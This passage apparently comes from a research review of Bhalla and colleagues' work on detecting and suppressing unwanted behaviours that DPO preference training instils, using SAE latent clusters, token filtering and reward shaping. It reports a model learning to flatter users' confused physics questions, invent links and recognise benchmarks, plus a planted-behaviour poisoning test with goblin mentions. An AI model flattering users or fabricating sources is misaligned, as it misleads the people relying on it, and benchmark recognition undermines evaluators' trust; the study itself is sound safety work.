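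*From Data to Behavior* (2026) avoids training a model on the dataset. Instead, it summarises the dataset as a vector, adds that vector to the model's activations and checks whether an unwanted behaviour appears. But the researcher has to choose which behaviour to check for. The pipelines based on latents need neither a model trained on the dataset nor a chosen behaviour, which is their clearest practical advantage over these methods.

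### Narrow behaviours that were hard to prevent

The prompt-conditioned pipeline found some behaviours so specific that ordinary tests would probably have missed them. For example, DPO taught the model to flatter users who asked confused or nonsensical physics questions, but hardly changed its scores on general sycophancy tests. In one pair from Dolci, the chosen answer describes the user's confusion as a sign of deep thinking.

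The pipeline found three other behaviours. One was adding links, mostly made up by the model, to answers about sensitive topics. Another was recognising well-known benchmarks from a description, which makes later test scores less trustworthy. The third was writing fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen answers contained these scenes in detail, while the rejected ones were refusals.

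Bhalla and colleagues wrote 100 test prompts for each behaviour and tried several ways of preventing it. The last column gives the best score among those attempts:

| Behaviour | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Best attempt to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in physics answers | Praise, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Made-up links | Total number | 37 | 412 | 354 |
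| Recognising benchmarks | Share named correctly | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Pond fan fiction | Average rating of seven typical elements | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

Only the reduction in made-up links was statistically significant, and it came from a simple text search that removed pairs with links in the chosen answer.

Removing whole clusters of prompts did no better. Recognition rose slightly, from 25% to 28%, when the cluster about benchmarks was removed, and removing the fan-fiction cluster raised the fan-fiction score from 3.87 to 3.91. These increases may be noise, but the lack of any decrease shows that a cluster can reveal a behaviour without containing all the data that teaches it.

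In the fan-fiction case, Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger set of similar stories in the earlier fine-tuning data. They suggest that DPO amplified a behavior the model already had, and that related pairs outside the cluster contributed. They also suspect that physics flattery is hard to separate from flattery in general, because Dolci contains few clear examples of flattery on other topics.

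Reward shaping worked well for traits with more examples, which supports this explanation. It could make the model more playful everywhere, or more poetic only in creative writing. But both experiments strengthened a trait, so they don't show that more examples would have made the unwanted behaviours easier to suppress.

A test with a planted behaviour had a clearer result. The researchers rewrote about 5% of the pairs so that the chosen answers mentioned goblins, and also added goblins to the earlier fine-tuning data. The trained model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to reasoning tests. Several interventions prevented this, but they used a direction or prompt written for the known behaviour. This is evidence that a distinctive habit can be removed, but it doesn't show that clusters can find one.

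### Formatting and the cost of narrow latents

The strongest evidence against always grouping latents comes from an experiment on formatting. DPO on Dolci made the model use more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent one of these increases at a time, then measured all five by searching the model's answers for the relevant characters. They scored each result on a scale where 0% is the rate after ordinary DPO and 100% is the rate before DPO.

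The researchers compared several ways of detecting the targeted formatting, including linear probes, differences of means and a single SAE latent for each kind of formatting. They used these detectors in token filtering, which excludes the flagged parts of an answer from training, and in reward shaping. Both methods worked well overall, but most versions also changed formatting they hadn't targeted. For example, a probe trained to detect bold text seemed to respond to heavy formatting in general.

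The single latents had fewer off-target effects but removed less of the targeted formatting. Bhalla and colleagues attribute both results to feature splitting. If one latent covers bold text in Markdown and another covers it in LaTeX, a method that uses only the Markdown latent will not affect tables but will miss bold text in LaTeX. They suggest using all the latents for an attribute would remove this limit.

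They didn't test that suggestion. The latents came from Llama Scope's public SAEs, not the SAE behind the 814 clusters, and the experiment had no condition with several latents per attribute.

The single latents may also look more precise than they are. A weaker intervention will have smaller off-target effects even if it is no more selective. Suppose a probe removes 90% of the increase in bold text and 60% of the increase in tables, while a latent removes 45% and 30%. The latent has half the off-target effect, but the ratio of intended to off-target effect is the same. A fair comparison would adjust each method until it removed the same amount of bold text, then compare the effects on tables.

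Adding latents would raise coverage, but how much the off-target effects grew would depend on which latents were added. A co-activation cluster might combine latents for bold text with latents for the headings and tables that often accompany it, and so act much like the probe.

To reduce only bold text, a researcher could instead use labelled examples to find latents that fire on bold text and not on other formatting. The researcher could add these latents one at a time and measure both bold text and tables after each training run, to see when the extra coverage starts to affect tables too much. As a related solution, Bhalla and colleagues propose representing formatting as a hierarchy, so that a researcher can penalise one branch, such as bold text, without penalising the others.
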